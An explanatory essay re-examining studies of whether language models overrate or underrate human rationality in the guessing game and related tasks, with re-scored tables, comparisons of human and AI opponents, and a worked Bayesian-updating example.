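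Kim does not argue that the rating is too low but assumes something like it, writing of "AI attribution bias" and hoping that training can calibrate what models believe about human rationality. The experiment included no human guesses, so it could not show that those beliefs need calibrating. The models also received no advice that they could have discounted, so the last step is a conjecture about a different kind of task.

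### Twenty against real people

A player who guesses 20 in a large crowd acts as if the others will average 30. With only three players, the same guess is consistent with expecting the others to average 35, because the player's own low number pulls the overall average down further. The students in Nagel's original sessions averaged 36.7, so the typical model in Kim's study behaved as if people reason slightly more than those students did.

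The best guess in a large crowd of ordinary students is about 24.5, and the highest median guess among the 21 models was 22. A model that underrates people should guess too high, but none of these models did if the humans in the prompt are ordinary students. GPT-4.1 mini's median guess of 12.5 was 12 points too low for such a crowd, though it would have been nearly perfect against game theorists.

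Whether 20 is too low or too high depends on the human players. It is below the best guess for eight of the 17 groups compared earlier and above it for nine. The eight include company chief executives, chess players, high-school pupils and most of the student samples. The nine are mainly newspaper readers who had a week or more to think, people with training in economics or finance, and students at Caltech.

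The word "humans" alone gives a model little reason to predict the guesses of game theorists. It gives some reason to predict those of people who would enter such a contest, and 20 is a reasonable compromise between the students and the newspaper readers. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* also suggests that models do not underrate people. It compared models' predictions with a large set of human decisions, and two of the models it tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, are among Kim's 21.

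The models that ignored the label did not predict human play any better. GPT-3.5 Turbo guessed 50, which was far too high and would have lost to most students. GPT-4.1 nano guessed 0, as if it expected humans to reason perfectly, and would also have lost.

### How much of the gap is warranted

Whether the typical guess of 0 was a good one against AIs depends on what the other AIs guess. In Kim's data, the 28 models guessed 8.6 on average when told they faced other AI models. In a large crowd with equal numbers of each model, the best guess would be about 5.8.

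If the 28 models' median guesses were entered in a single contest, the average would be 7.8 and the target 5.2. Thirteen of the guesses are 0, the equilibrium, and the other fifteen range from 1 to 50. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win with a guess of 5, and the thirteen models at 0 would miss by more than 5 points. If only the 21 models that told their opponents apart took part, the target would fall to 2.7 and GPT-4, the oldest of them, would win with a guess of 1. The models at 0 would win only if they played among themselves, and they would then share the prize.

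The correct guess was 24.5 for Nagel's students and 5.8 for all 28 models, so a gap of 18.7 points was warranted. The typical model's gap was 20 points, only 1.3 more. But its guess of 20 for the students was 4.5 points too low, and its guess of 0 for the AIs was 5.8 points too low. It overrated both groups, and the AIs slightly more.

The individual models made very different mistakes. In this table, a negative error means that a model guessed too low.

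| Model | Median against humans | Median against other AIs | Error against students | Error against the 28 models | Gap minus warranted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | −2.7 | −5.8 | +3.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.5 | 0 | −12.0 | −5.8 | −6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19 | 8 | −5.5 | +2.2 | −7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | −2.5 | +9.2 | −11.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22 | 22 | −2.5 | +16.2 | −18.7 |

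Only GPT-5 exaggerated the difference between the students and the AIs. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o underestimated it, mostly or partly because they expected too little of other AIs. Claude 3.5 Haiku treated everyone alike and did well against the students, but guessed 16 points too high against the AIs. None of these four models guessed too high against the students.

The results also depend on whether medians or averages are used. The typical guess of 0 does not reflect the trials in which a model guessed higher. The 21 models' average guesses were 19.0 against humans and 4.9 against other AIs, a gap of 14.2 points before rounding. That is 4.5 points less than the warranted gap. Nearly all of the error in the averages comes from the guesses against humans, which were 5.5 points too low, while those against AIs were less than a point too low.

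The result also depends on which AIs the model should have had in mind. Two old models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, contribute about a third of the average of 8.6, and without them the target would be 4.1. Few people in late 2026 would think of either when they hear "other AI models". A player might also wonder what the other AIs believe about their opponents. If those AIs think they are playing humans, they average 20.0 and the target rises to 13.3.

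| AI opponents | Their average guess | Number to aim for | Warranted gap, if the humans are students (24.5) | Warranted gap, if the humans are *Expansión* readers (17.0) | Warranted gap, if the humans are game theorists (12.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 28 models | 8.6 | 5.8 | 18.7 | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| The 21 that differentiated | 4.9 | 3.3 | 21.2 | 13.7 | 9.4 |
| The 12 with a median of 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 23.5 | 16.0 | 11.7 |
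| All 28, if they think they face humans | 20.0 | 13.3 | 11.2 | 3.7 | −0.6 |

Whether a gap of 20 points is a bias depends on which humans are compared with which AIs. The gap is too small for students compared with the strongest models, and about three times too large for game theorists compared with all 28. In the bottom right corner, a model should guess lower against the humans than against the AIs. For the most natural comparison, ordinary people with recent models, the gap looks about right.

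Newer models may also be more alike in this respect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports an experiment in which 25 models from seven providers played 38 games against each other and against fixed strategies. The models came to resemble each other in competitive games. If that holds in the guessing game, guessing 0 against current AIs would be safer than it was in 2025.

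When every model expects the others to guess 0, every model guesses 0, and the expectation is correct because they all hold it. A model's belief about other AIs can therefore become accurate without any evidence about them. Its belief about people cannot become accurate without evidence, because what models expect of students doesn't affect what the students guess.

### What the prompts leave open

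Kim's prompts did not say what kind of humans were playing, and the wording of the AI labels is uncertain. The methods section prints the prompts with "other AI models" and "AI models like you", but the results section describes the same conditions as "advanced AI models" and "advanced AI models like you". The word "advanced" would change the right answer, because a player who reads it can ignore GPT-3.5 Turbo and aim for 1 or 3 instead of 6. The code is public, so others can check which wording the prompts used.

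Small changes of wording are hard to avoid in such experiments. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) replaces vague labels with exact ones. In one condition, the prompt states the opponent's level of reasoning and explains what a player at that level does. In another, the model gets no description and can only look up the opponent's past choices. But the description of the opponent changes form between levels 4 and 5, so a difference in play between those levels could come from the deeper opponent or from the new wording. Kim likewise lists the phrase "like you", the answer format and the instruction to think step by step as possible influences, and calls for tests with other prompts.

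A model could also produce the whole pattern from memory. If it had learned the typical human answer of 22 and the equilibrium of 0, and associated AI with perfect rationality, it would answer 22 for humans and 0 for AIs without predicting anything. Ten of the 21 models had medians between 21 and 22 against humans. Recall would produce those medians, but so would careful play based on a predicted average of 32 or 33.

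Teo argues that language models retrieve a level of reasoning for a type of game instead of working it out. The evidence comes partly from a public goods game, in which players decide each round how much money to put into a pot that benefits everyone. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it did, so they responded to the kind of game. But a selfish player who reasons about the end of the game would cut contributions in the last round, and the models did not, even when the prompt pointed out that it was the last round. People's contributions fell over the rounds, while the models' stayed flat or rose.

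Teo tested only one family of fairly small models, Qwen 2.5, so the finding may not apply to the models in Kim's study. Teo reports that the models in the 38-game comparison did stop cooperating in the last round of a game with a known end. Kim also rejects surface-level pattern matching as an explanation, since "like you" lowered the guesses further than "other AI models" did. This is weak evidence against pattern matching, because a remembered association between rational players and a guess of 0 could be stronger when the prompt leaves no doubt about who the other players are.

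If the models were recalling textbook facts, their expectations of humans would have better evidence behind them than their expectations of AIs. Three decades of experiments have shown that students guess well above 0. There was no comparable body of evidence on how AIs guess, so a remembered 0 for AIs would come from the theory of ideal players.

### Playing against copies of oneself

If a player is sure that "AI models like you" means exact copies, which always make the same choice, a guess of 0 is no more rational than any other guess. The copies all tie and share the prize whatever number they choose. For example, if they all guess 60, the average is 60 and the target is 40, so they all miss by 20, but each gets the same share as if they had all guessed 0 and hit the target.

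The usual argument for guessing 0 assumes that one player can guess a little lower while everyone else's guess stays the same. Copies can't do this, because whatever leads one of them to guess lower leads them all to. But the argument applies again if the copies are slightly unreliable. If there is any chance that some of them will stay at 60, those that move to 59 will sometimes have the prize to themselves and will never do worse than share it equally.

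Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, turn this into a general theory. Let b be the probability, as a player sees it, that the opponent will make the same change of plan as the player does. In a symmetric game for two, a shared strategy s is stable if, for every alternative t,

u(s, s) ≥ b · u(t, t) + (1 − b) · u(t, s),

where u(t, s) is the payoff from playing t against s. When b is 0, this is the ordinary condition for a Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, the player compares only outcomes in which both do the same thing, and the best of these is stable.

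Similarity can remove the reason to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players who cooperate get 2 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets nothing. By ordinary reasoning, a player should defect, because defecting earns one more whatever the opponent does. With similarity b, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting expects b · 1 + (1 − b) · 3 = 3 − 2b, which is no better than the 2 from mutual cooperation once b reaches one-half. Kundu and colleagues find the same threshold for their version of the game.

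Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Under evidential decision theory, a player's own choice is evidence about what a similar player will choose, which favors cooperation. Under causal decision theory, the player should take the other's move as given and defect, because their own choice does not affect it. A model that follows evidential decision theory could treat opponents "like you" differently from other AIs even if it rated both as equally rational.

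Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a similarity score between 0% and 100% and had them play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Without a score, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, with most of the change occurring by 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in seven of ten trials, but never at 100%. The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoff and rarely the common good, so they seem to have cooperated more out of self-interest than kindness toward similar models.

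The models often based the calculation on very little evidence. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini 3 Flash and two other models sometimes cooperated after reading only that a score existed but was unavailable. The words "like you" may have the same effect, since they suggest similarity without giving evidence of it.

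They also leave open what kind of similarity Kim meant. "AI models like you" could mean copies, models from the same company or models of similar ability. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026), which found that cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other player to reason in the same way, not on whether the other player was the same model.

Telling a model who its opponent is also has unstable effects. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play 20 rounds of a public goods game. Each model was told either that its partner was another AI agent or, falsely, that it was playing a copy of itself. When both players were told to put collective welfare first, all four models gave less to a supposed copy, by 0.4 to 2.8 points out of 10. When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had selfish instructions, they were often more generous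 to a copy. After Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped repeating them every round and no longer asked for reasoning, no difference was larger than 1.3 points, and several changed direction.

Kim's numbers suggest a simpler reason for the lower guesses against AIs "like you", one that doesn't require a model to rank itself above its peers. The 12 models that favored 0 averaged 0.35 under that label, so the number to aim for in a crowd of their copies would be about 0.2, compared with 5.8 against all 28 models. These 12 were right to guess lower against models like themselves than against AIs in general, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo. Often, the change was that a model chose 0 more consistently when it knew more about its opponents. GPT-4.1's median guess, for example, was 0 under both AI labels, but its average fell from 5.1 to 0.9.

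The other nine models erred in the opposite direction. Their guesses against AIs like themselves averaged 6.9, but the target for a crowd with that average is 4.6. These models guessed too high for a crowd of their own copies, so they can hardly have been overrating those copies.

### Human and AI labels in later experiments

Tests of 2026 models tend to change either the game or the opponent's label. Huang and colleagues, for instance, had recent models play the guessing game against recorded human players, which Kim did not do, but included no AI opponents for comparison. Later experiments that compare humans with AIs use other tasks, and are more informative about loyalty to a group than about expectations of how its members will reason.

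In one of these tasks, the model has nothing to predict. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, assigned 64 AI agents to two arbitrary groups and had them divide points between pairs of recipients. The agents chose from 13 splits, in which more for one recipient always meant less for the other. When both groups were AIs, the agents favored their own group. When the instructions described the other group as entirely human, the favoritism disappeared, and the agents chose splits near the middle. The researchers attribute this to a norm of fairness towards humans that the models learned in training.

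Dislike of a group would show up here, as it would in the dictator game. The agents showed no sign of disliking humans, and treated them better than they treated a rival group of AIs. A preference bias against people is therefore unlikely to explain the gap in Kim's study. It would also be an odd explanation, because a model that guesses too high makes it easier for the humans to win.

A second task measures how often models follow others into error. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), 12 models answered questions after seeing the answers of a majority. They went along with a majority of unlabeled peers 13.3% of the time, and with a majority of AIs 17.4% of the time when the setting contrasted AIs with humans. An arbitrary division into groups, which carries no information about ability, raised the 13.3% rate to 16.4%. A sense of which group is their own is therefore enough to produce most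 of the increase, even if the models don't believe that AIs reason better than people.

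## Whether language models overrate or underrate human players

Kim's prompts described the opponents in a few words, so the right guess depended on which humans a model assumed they were. Alekseenko and colleagues took 16 versions of the guessing game from five published experiments and described to the models in more detail who had played each one, such as first-year economics students or the audience at a game theory conference. Five language models each made 50 guesses in every version. Some of the original experiments reported the average human guess, so one can calculate what a model should have guessed.

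*AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, HSE University's press release about the study, says that the models overestimate how logical people are and often lose by playing "too smart". If that is right, the models' bias is the opposite of the one Kim described.

The evidence for this claim is that most of the models' guesses were lower than the human averages. But a player who predicted the students' guesses perfectly would also have guessed below their average. Alekseenko and colleagues compared average guesses and did not enter the models in contests, so the models did not lose to anyone.

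The paper also claims, more carefully, that models "see competitors as more sophisticated agents than human players do". This can be true even if the models overestimate nobody, because human players underestimate each other. In a group of 18 with p at two-thirds, the average student guess of 36.7 would be right only if the others averaged 56. In the early version of the study, GPT-4o's average guess against the same students was 21.2, which would be right if they averaged 32.4. GPT-4o therefore treated the students as more sophisticated than they treated each other, and the average its guess implied was much closer to their actual average of 36.7.

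### The preprint scored against the best response

The study's two versions tested different models, so their results should not be mixed. The preprint, from early 2025, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the small Llama 3.1 8B. The revised version, published in the *Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization*, kept the two GPT models and replaced the others with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick.

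The next table re-scores the preprint's results for the four 18-player versions for which the average human guess is available. It compares each model's average guess with the guess that would hit its own target. Errors are in brackets, and a minus sign means the model guessed too low, as if people reasoned further than they do.

| | Students, p = 1/2 | Students, p = 2/3 | Economics students, p = 2/3 | Game theory audience, p = 2/3 |
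|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human guess | 27.1 | 36.7 | 29.3 | 19.0 |
| Best guess | 13.1 | 24.0 | 19.2 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 16.9 (+3.8) | 21.2 (−2.9) | 23.7 (+4.5) | 5.9 (−6.5) |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.7 (+1.6) | 18.0 (−6.0) | 22.6 (+3.5) | 4.1 (−8.3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.3 (−2.9) | 17.8 (−6.3) | 22.8 (+3.6) | 7.4 (−5.0) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 13.4 (+0.3) | 9.8 (−14.2) | 13.5 (−5.7) | 2.7 (−9.7) |
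| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.1 (+29.0) | 35.7 (+11.7) | 41.8 (+22.7) | 37.8 (+25.4) |

The table's 16 averages for models other than Llama are all below the human average, but only ten are below the best guess. GPT-4o's averages are about 11 points lower than people's across the four versions, yet its errors against the best guess almost cancel out because it underrated the economics students and overrated the game theorists.

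None of the five models guessed too low throughout. Gemini 1.5 Flash came closest, with three guesses well below the best one and a fourth almost exactly right. Even the fourth is doubtful, because it was the average of 50 answers, 13.4, with a standard deviation of 19.5, so many of the individual answers must have been far from the best guess. Llama guessed too high throughout, but it guessed about 40 whoever the opponents were, so its high guesses don't seem to reflect an estimate of any particular opponent.

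The other four models all got the direction of the difference between economics students and game theorists right but overstated its size, as an exaggerated stereotype would. The best guesses are 6.8 points apart, while the models' guesses were 10.8 to 18.5 points apart.

The same four models guessed between 5 and 10 points too low against the game theorists. This is the preprint's best evidence that models overrate some people, but it covers only experts.

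### The published version

Newer models produce different results. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4's guesses averaged 12.72 against students when p was one-half. The students' own guesses had averaged 27.05, about 14 points higher, so Claude looks too sophisticated if the aim is to resemble them. For winning the game, however, its average was less than half a point from the best guess of 13.1.

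Llama 4 Maverick clearly guessed too low in the same game. Its average of 2.00 would have been right only if the students had averaged about 4. Its much smaller predecessor guessed too high, with an average of 42. When p was two-thirds, the five models' averages against the same kind of students ranged from 2.80 to 22.24. The best guess was 24.0, so all five were too low, although the highest missed by less than 2 points.

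Against game theorists, the models in the published version also seem to have guessed too low. HSE University reports that they tended to choose numbers close to 0, which it says typically win in that setting. But the game theorists in the original experiment averaged 19, so a guess of 0 would have missed the target by about 12 points.

The published study also tested Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Dolan reports that the smallest guessed at or above the human average and the largest guessed much closer to 0. More capable models in this family reasoned further, but further reasoning improves a guess only until it reaches the target. Beyond that point, a model needs a better estimate of how far people reason.

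### Playing as a student or against students

All these scores are harder to interpret because the preprint's prompt, after naming the opponents, described the model as belonging to the same group and having "the same skills, knowledge, level of intelligence, education, etc." The prompt then asked for a number and the reasons for it.

A model can follow this instruction by imitating a student or by using everything it knows to beat students. It should guess about 36.7 if it is imitating a student and about 24.0 if it is trying to win. A guess of 21 might come from a model that is trying to win but slightly underestimates the average, or from one that imitates students poorly, and we can't tell which from the guess alone.

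In some answers, models plainly imitated their opponents and lowered their own standard of play to match. In one version, the opponents had low scores on the cognitive reflection test, which consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. In one response, Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated that most people would guess about 50, took two-thirds of that, and settled on 35 because, as a person with a low score, "I tend to go with my first instinct".

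Across its 50 answers in this version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 41.9. The best guess against 23 opponents picking at random would have been 32.9, so even a very low opinion of these people does not justify 41.9, which would be right only if they averaged 64. The same model averaged 46.7 in a three-person game against angry opponents with p at 0.7, where the best guess against random players is 30.4. Scoring these answers as beliefs about the opponents would make Claude look extremely contemptuous, but it may have been playing the part of a careless or angry person.

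In describing the study, HSE University presents the test scores and emotions as facts about the opponents, while Dolan presents them as traits the models had to simulate. Both descriptions are accurate because the prompt assigned the traits to every player, including the model.

### What the written reasons add

In other answers, the models did reason about their opponents. Against people with high scores on the cognitive reflection test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the level-k guesses of 50, 33, 22 and 15. It then used studies in which even analytical players stop after two or three steps to predict its opponents' guesses, and chose 14 to undercut them.

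A response from GPT-4o shows that a model can choose a reasonable number while holding a mistaken belief about people. Playing against one economics student, GPT-4o described the equilibrium of 0 but rejected it because the student had no training in game theory. It predicted guesses between 20 and 30 and chose 22. Real students in that game averaged 35.6, so it expected too much of them. It also chose a number inside its predicted range, although two-thirds of the middle of that range is about 17. If the same reasoning had produced 22 in a group of 18 economics students, the guess would have been about 3 points too high, and GPT-4o would have seemed to underrate people slightly.

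Changing the rules also tests whether a model has a stable expectation of students. Two versions of the game had 16 students and p at one-half, but one used the mean of the guesses and the other the median. The original experiment found no significant difference in how people played the two versions. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 9.1 under the mean and 26.9 under the median, which would make sense if it expected similar students to guess about 19 in one game and 54 in the other. GPT-4o's average guess rose from 15.7 to 23.4. At least some of these guesses depended more on the form of the question than on any stable expectation of students.

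Alekseenko and colleagues list as a limitation that the prompts did not mention a prize. People in the original experiments played for money, and without a stated reward, a model may have been less likely to prioritise winning over imitation.

### A mistake that beliefs cannot explain

With two players, 0 is the best choice whatever the opponent does. In the preprint, the models' average choices ranged from 21.3 to 44.7 against an economics student and from 10.3 to 45.5 against someone from a conference audience. The models in the published version also did not consistently choose 0, and according to Dolan, none of their explanations identified 0 as the dominant choice.

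Neither overrating nor underrating the opponent would make 24 a better guess than 0 here, so this is a mistake in play. It also casts doubt on whether some of the good guesses in larger groups came from calculating a best response. In the preprint, GPT-4o averaged 24.1 against one economics student and 23.7 against seventeen. A player calculating a best response would have noticed that the games are different. GPT-4o may have applied the same rule of thumb to both, which in the larger group happened to give a guess within 5 points of the best one.

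Other models have solved the two-player game. In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Kader and Lee (2025) collected 100 answers from each of six models. Only o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before answering, played almost exactly as a fully rational player would. The failure is limited to particular models and prompts.

### Predicting choices between gambles

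The strongest evidence that models overrate people comes from a task without opponents. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, a 2025 conference paper, Ryan Liu and colleagues asked models to predict which of two gambles a person would choose. They compared the predictions with human choices in 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people.

The benchmark for a rational choice was expected value, which is the sum of the possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A 50% chance of $12 has an expected value of $6, so a player who maximizes expected value takes it over a certain $5, though many people would prefer the $5.

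When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting people's choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the option of higher expected value, but only 0.61 with the choices people made. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the option of higher expected value. GPT-4 Turbo's results were similar. Predictions by the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, had a weaker correlation with expected value, at 0.57.

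Step-by-step reasoning seems to be part of the cause. Without it, GPT-4o's correlation with expected value was 0.28, below the human figure. GPT-4 Turbo's quick predictions were best explained as usually treating people as roughly rational but sometimes ignoring the probabilities completely. Reasoning made both models somewhat better at predicting people and much more likely to predict the textbook answer.

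If 65% of people would take the better gamble, a forecaster who has to predict one person's choice should name that gamble every time, and will then seem to expect people to be more consistent than they are. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by also asking what percentage of people would choose each option. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's answers still had a correlation of 0.85 with expected value, so the form of the question does not fully explain the overestimate.

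A more serious objection is that the prompts described people as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". A model that followed this description literally would predict the option with the higher expected value, even if it could otherwise predict that real people often choose differently.

The payment rule also makes expected value an imperfect standard. Participants received 10% of their reward as a bonus, or nothing if the reward was negative. Under this rule, a certain $10 pays a bonus of $1, while an even chance of winning or losing $50 has an expected value of zero but an expected bonus of $2.50. A person who wanted the largest expected bonus should take the gamble, but the benchmark would count that choice as irrational. How much of the gap between people and models this explains depends on how many problems involved losses.

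When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational, and closer to what people had done, than its predictions for people. GPT-4o could therefore predict less rational choices, and the word "person" seems to have made its predictions more rational than people's actual choices.

People make a similar mistake about each other. In a second task, Liu and colleagues showed models 47 choices between sets of candies and asked how strongly each choice suggested a liking for one particular candy. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.95 with the conclusions of a model that assumes rational choice, and at 0.97 with people's ranking. Earlier research found that people expect others to be closer to neutral about risk than they really are. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict the choices between gambles, so their study cannot show whether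 models overrate human rationality more than people do.

A model's own choices can differ from those it predicts people will make. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave older models classic psychology questions that reveal human biases. On questions about preferences, including attitudes to risk, larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers. Claude 3 Opus did so on four of six questions, compared with one for the earlier Claude 2. On questions about beliefs, such as estimating probabilities, larger and more advanced models gave more rational answers, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly. Yet in Liu and colleagues' experiment, Claude 3 Opus predicted that people would mostly maximize expected value. One possible reason for the difference is that many textbooks include the famous questions along with the usual human answers, but not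 thousands of ordinary gambles.

### Why gambles and games need different predictions

A model can be right about how people choose between gambles and wrong about how they play the guessing game, or the reverse. A person who takes a certain $5 over a 50% chance of $12 may simply dislike risk, which hardly matters in the guessing game. Guesses there depend on what people believe about each other, which the gambles don't test. Even a model that expected everyone to maximize their expected payoff could predict an average guess well above 0, since a level-1 player does so and guesses 33.

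If the overestimate did carry over, models would guess too low, because they would expect too few careless guesses and so predict too low an average. In Kim's results and the re-scored results for p at two-thirds against ordinary students, models mostly did guess too low, but the errors were small for several of them. GPT-4o's median guess against Kim's unspecified humans was 22, only 2.5 points below the best guess for a large crowd of students, even though its predictions about gambles were among the most rational.

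In a game, the model also has to turn its prediction into a choice, which it doesn't have to do when predicting a gamble. GPT-4o's answer of 22 in the two-player game shows that this step can go wrong.

### Levels and tau for language models

Another way to compare language models with people is to fit level-k and cognitive hierarchy models to both. Kader and Lee did this for the guessing game with 11 players and p at two-thirds, Costa-Gomes and Crawford's series of two-person guessing games, and the 11–20 game, in which players try to ask for exactly one less than the opponent. The table gives their estimates of tau, the average number of steps of reasoning. A dash means Kader and Lee left the language model out because it could not reliably answer practice questions about the best response.

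| Player | Guessing game | Two-person guessing games | 11–20 game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | – | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | – | 0.00 |
| o1-preview | 4.42 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 4.00 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| Human subjects | 0.00 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

Every model took more steps than people in the guessing game and fewer in the 11–20 game, so neither result holds for models and humans in general. The human figures are just as uneven. Kader and Lee estimated a tau of 0.00 for Nagel's students by fitting the whole distribution of guesses, with a margin of error from 0 to 1.09. Camerer and colleagues estimated 1.1 for the same students by matching the average guess. A tau of 0 would mean that none of the students reasoned strategically, although almost half guessed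 close to 33 or 22.

The estimates also change sharply with the rules. GPT-4's tau was 2.39 when p was two-thirds and 0.56 when p was one-half. When p was four-thirds, so that players had to reason towards higher numbers, every model had a tau of 0 except o1-preview, which had 0.95. All the models could find a good answer in that game when told what the other players had chosen. Kader and Lee suggest that the models' training data mostly covered versions in which players reason towards lower numbers. If so, tau partly measures memory of the game in those familiar versions.

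Kader and Lee treat a higher tau as greater strategic sophistication. Tau is a fair description of reasoning depth but a poor guide to who would win against people. In the cognitive hierarchy model, GPT-4's tau implies an average guess of about 27, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's about 24.5 and o1-preview's about 17.5. The best guess against ten of Nagel's students would be 23.7. On these rough figures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have been within a point of the best guess, while o1-preview, which reasoned furthest, would have missed by the most.

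A high tau also does not show that a model rates human players highly. Kader and Lee changed the rules but not the opponents, so they could not separate what a model can work out from what it expects others to work out. A guess of 10 from o1-preview might mean that it overrates people, or that it is giving the most sophisticated answer it can to what looks like a test.

Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that their level of reasoning depended largely on their size. Changing other settings, such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, could bring a model's spread of answers closer to the human spread but did not reproduce the reasoning behind it. People's guesses differ partly because some people take one step of reasoning and others take two, whereas one model's repeated answers may differ only because of added randomness around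 the same level.

### Predicting a whole population of players

A good model of people predicts how much they differ as well as what they do on average. In 2026, Huang and colleagues tested 20 language models on this, using records from tens of thousands of players in more than 50 countries. The sample for games was 6,279 people. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are much newer than those in the studies of gambles and levels.

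The general-purpose models tended to underestimate how much people's responses vary. They predicted the average response more accurately than models trained specifically on human behavior, but the specialized models reproduced the variation better. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 did best overall, across tasks that also included surveys and personality tests.

In the guessing game, a player mainly needs to estimate the average guess accurately. Three people who guess 20, 35 and 50 have the same average as three who all guess 35, so both groups produce the same target for an outsider. The spread still affects how close the nearest rival is likely to be. These results make it less likely that current models lose to people because they badly misjudge the typical person, but an overall accuracy score does not show whether the models' remaining errors are overestimates or underestimates.

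*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (November 2026) also found that general-purpose models did worse than specialized ones. It measured how far each model's distribution of choices was from the human distribution in seven economic games. Versions of Qwen and Gemini Flash were further from the human distribution than most of the models built to predict decisions. The best of those specialized models reduced the distance by 10.5 percentage points of the available range compared with Qwen, and by 17.9 points compared with Gemini Flash. These differences are large, but they only measure how closely the models' choices resemble people's, and a distribution can be too narrow without being too rational.

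*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with people across all 144 basic types of game with two players and two options each. In coordination games, where the players do best by settling on compatible choices, pairs of the open model GPT-OSS succeeded 44–56% of the time, close to the 47–53% for people. The other models succeeded only 17–33% of the time. The paper also estimates how strongly each model responds to payoffs, using quantal response with the belief about the opponent held fixed. This estimate measures the precision of the model's own play, not the precision it expects from a human opponent.

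In some games, a model must predict the whole distribution of people's choices to play well. Suppose that in the 11–20 game 10% of people request 20, 35% request 19, 30% request 18 and 25% request 17, for an average of 18.3. A model that predicted 18 for everyone would choose 17 and earn 23 on average, including the bonus. Choosing 18 would earn 25, because more people request 19 than 18. The model would have reasoned one step too far against these people, even though it predicted their average almost exactly.

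## Learning how humans play, from data and during a game

If a model's only information about its opponents is that they are human, it has to start with some expectation about people in general. Several groups of students have guessed about 36 on average, so that is a reasonable average to expect from strangers. Such a starting expectation is defensible only if the model revises it in response to evidence, for example when these particular opponents guess much lower.

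### How much one round should change

Bayes' rule gives the right size for a change in belief. It multiplies a player's starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than the other.

Suppose a player has 17 opponents and gives nine-to-one odds that they are novices, whose guesses average 36, rather than experts, whose guesses average 19. These averages are close to those of Nagel's students and the game theorists. In both groups, individual guesses have a standard deviation of 20. The player then learns that the 17 opponents' guesses averaged 22 in the first round.

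An average of 17 guesses varies much less than a single guess. Its standard deviation is 20/√17, or 4.85, so 22 is 2.9 standard deviations below what novices would produce and only 0.6 above what experts would. If such averages follow a normal distribution, the likelihood ratio in favor of experts is

exp[((22 − 36)² − (22 − 19)²) / (2 × 4.85²)] = exp(3.97) ≈ 53.

The odds on experts were 1 to 9. Multiplying by 53 makes them 5.9 to 1, a probability of about 86%.

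| What the player starts with and sees | Likelihood ratio for experts | Chance that they are experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-to-one odds on novices, no evidence | 1 | 10% |
| The same odds, one opponent guesses 22 | 1.3 | 12% |
| The same odds, 17 opponents average 30 | 0.16 | 2% |
| The same odds, 17 opponents average 22 | 53 | 86% |
| The same odds and average, but the 17 guesses are worth only 8 independent ones | 6.5 | 42% |
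| 999-to-one odds on novices, 17 opponents average 22 | 53 | 5% |

A player is therefore right to barely react to a single low guess, but wrong to barely react to seventeen unless the opponents had talked to each other or the player had very strong reasons for the opening odds. If those odds were 999 to one against experts, it would take a second, independent result like the first to make experts the more likely explanation. A player who starts by giving experts zero probability will never revise that estimate, whatever the results.

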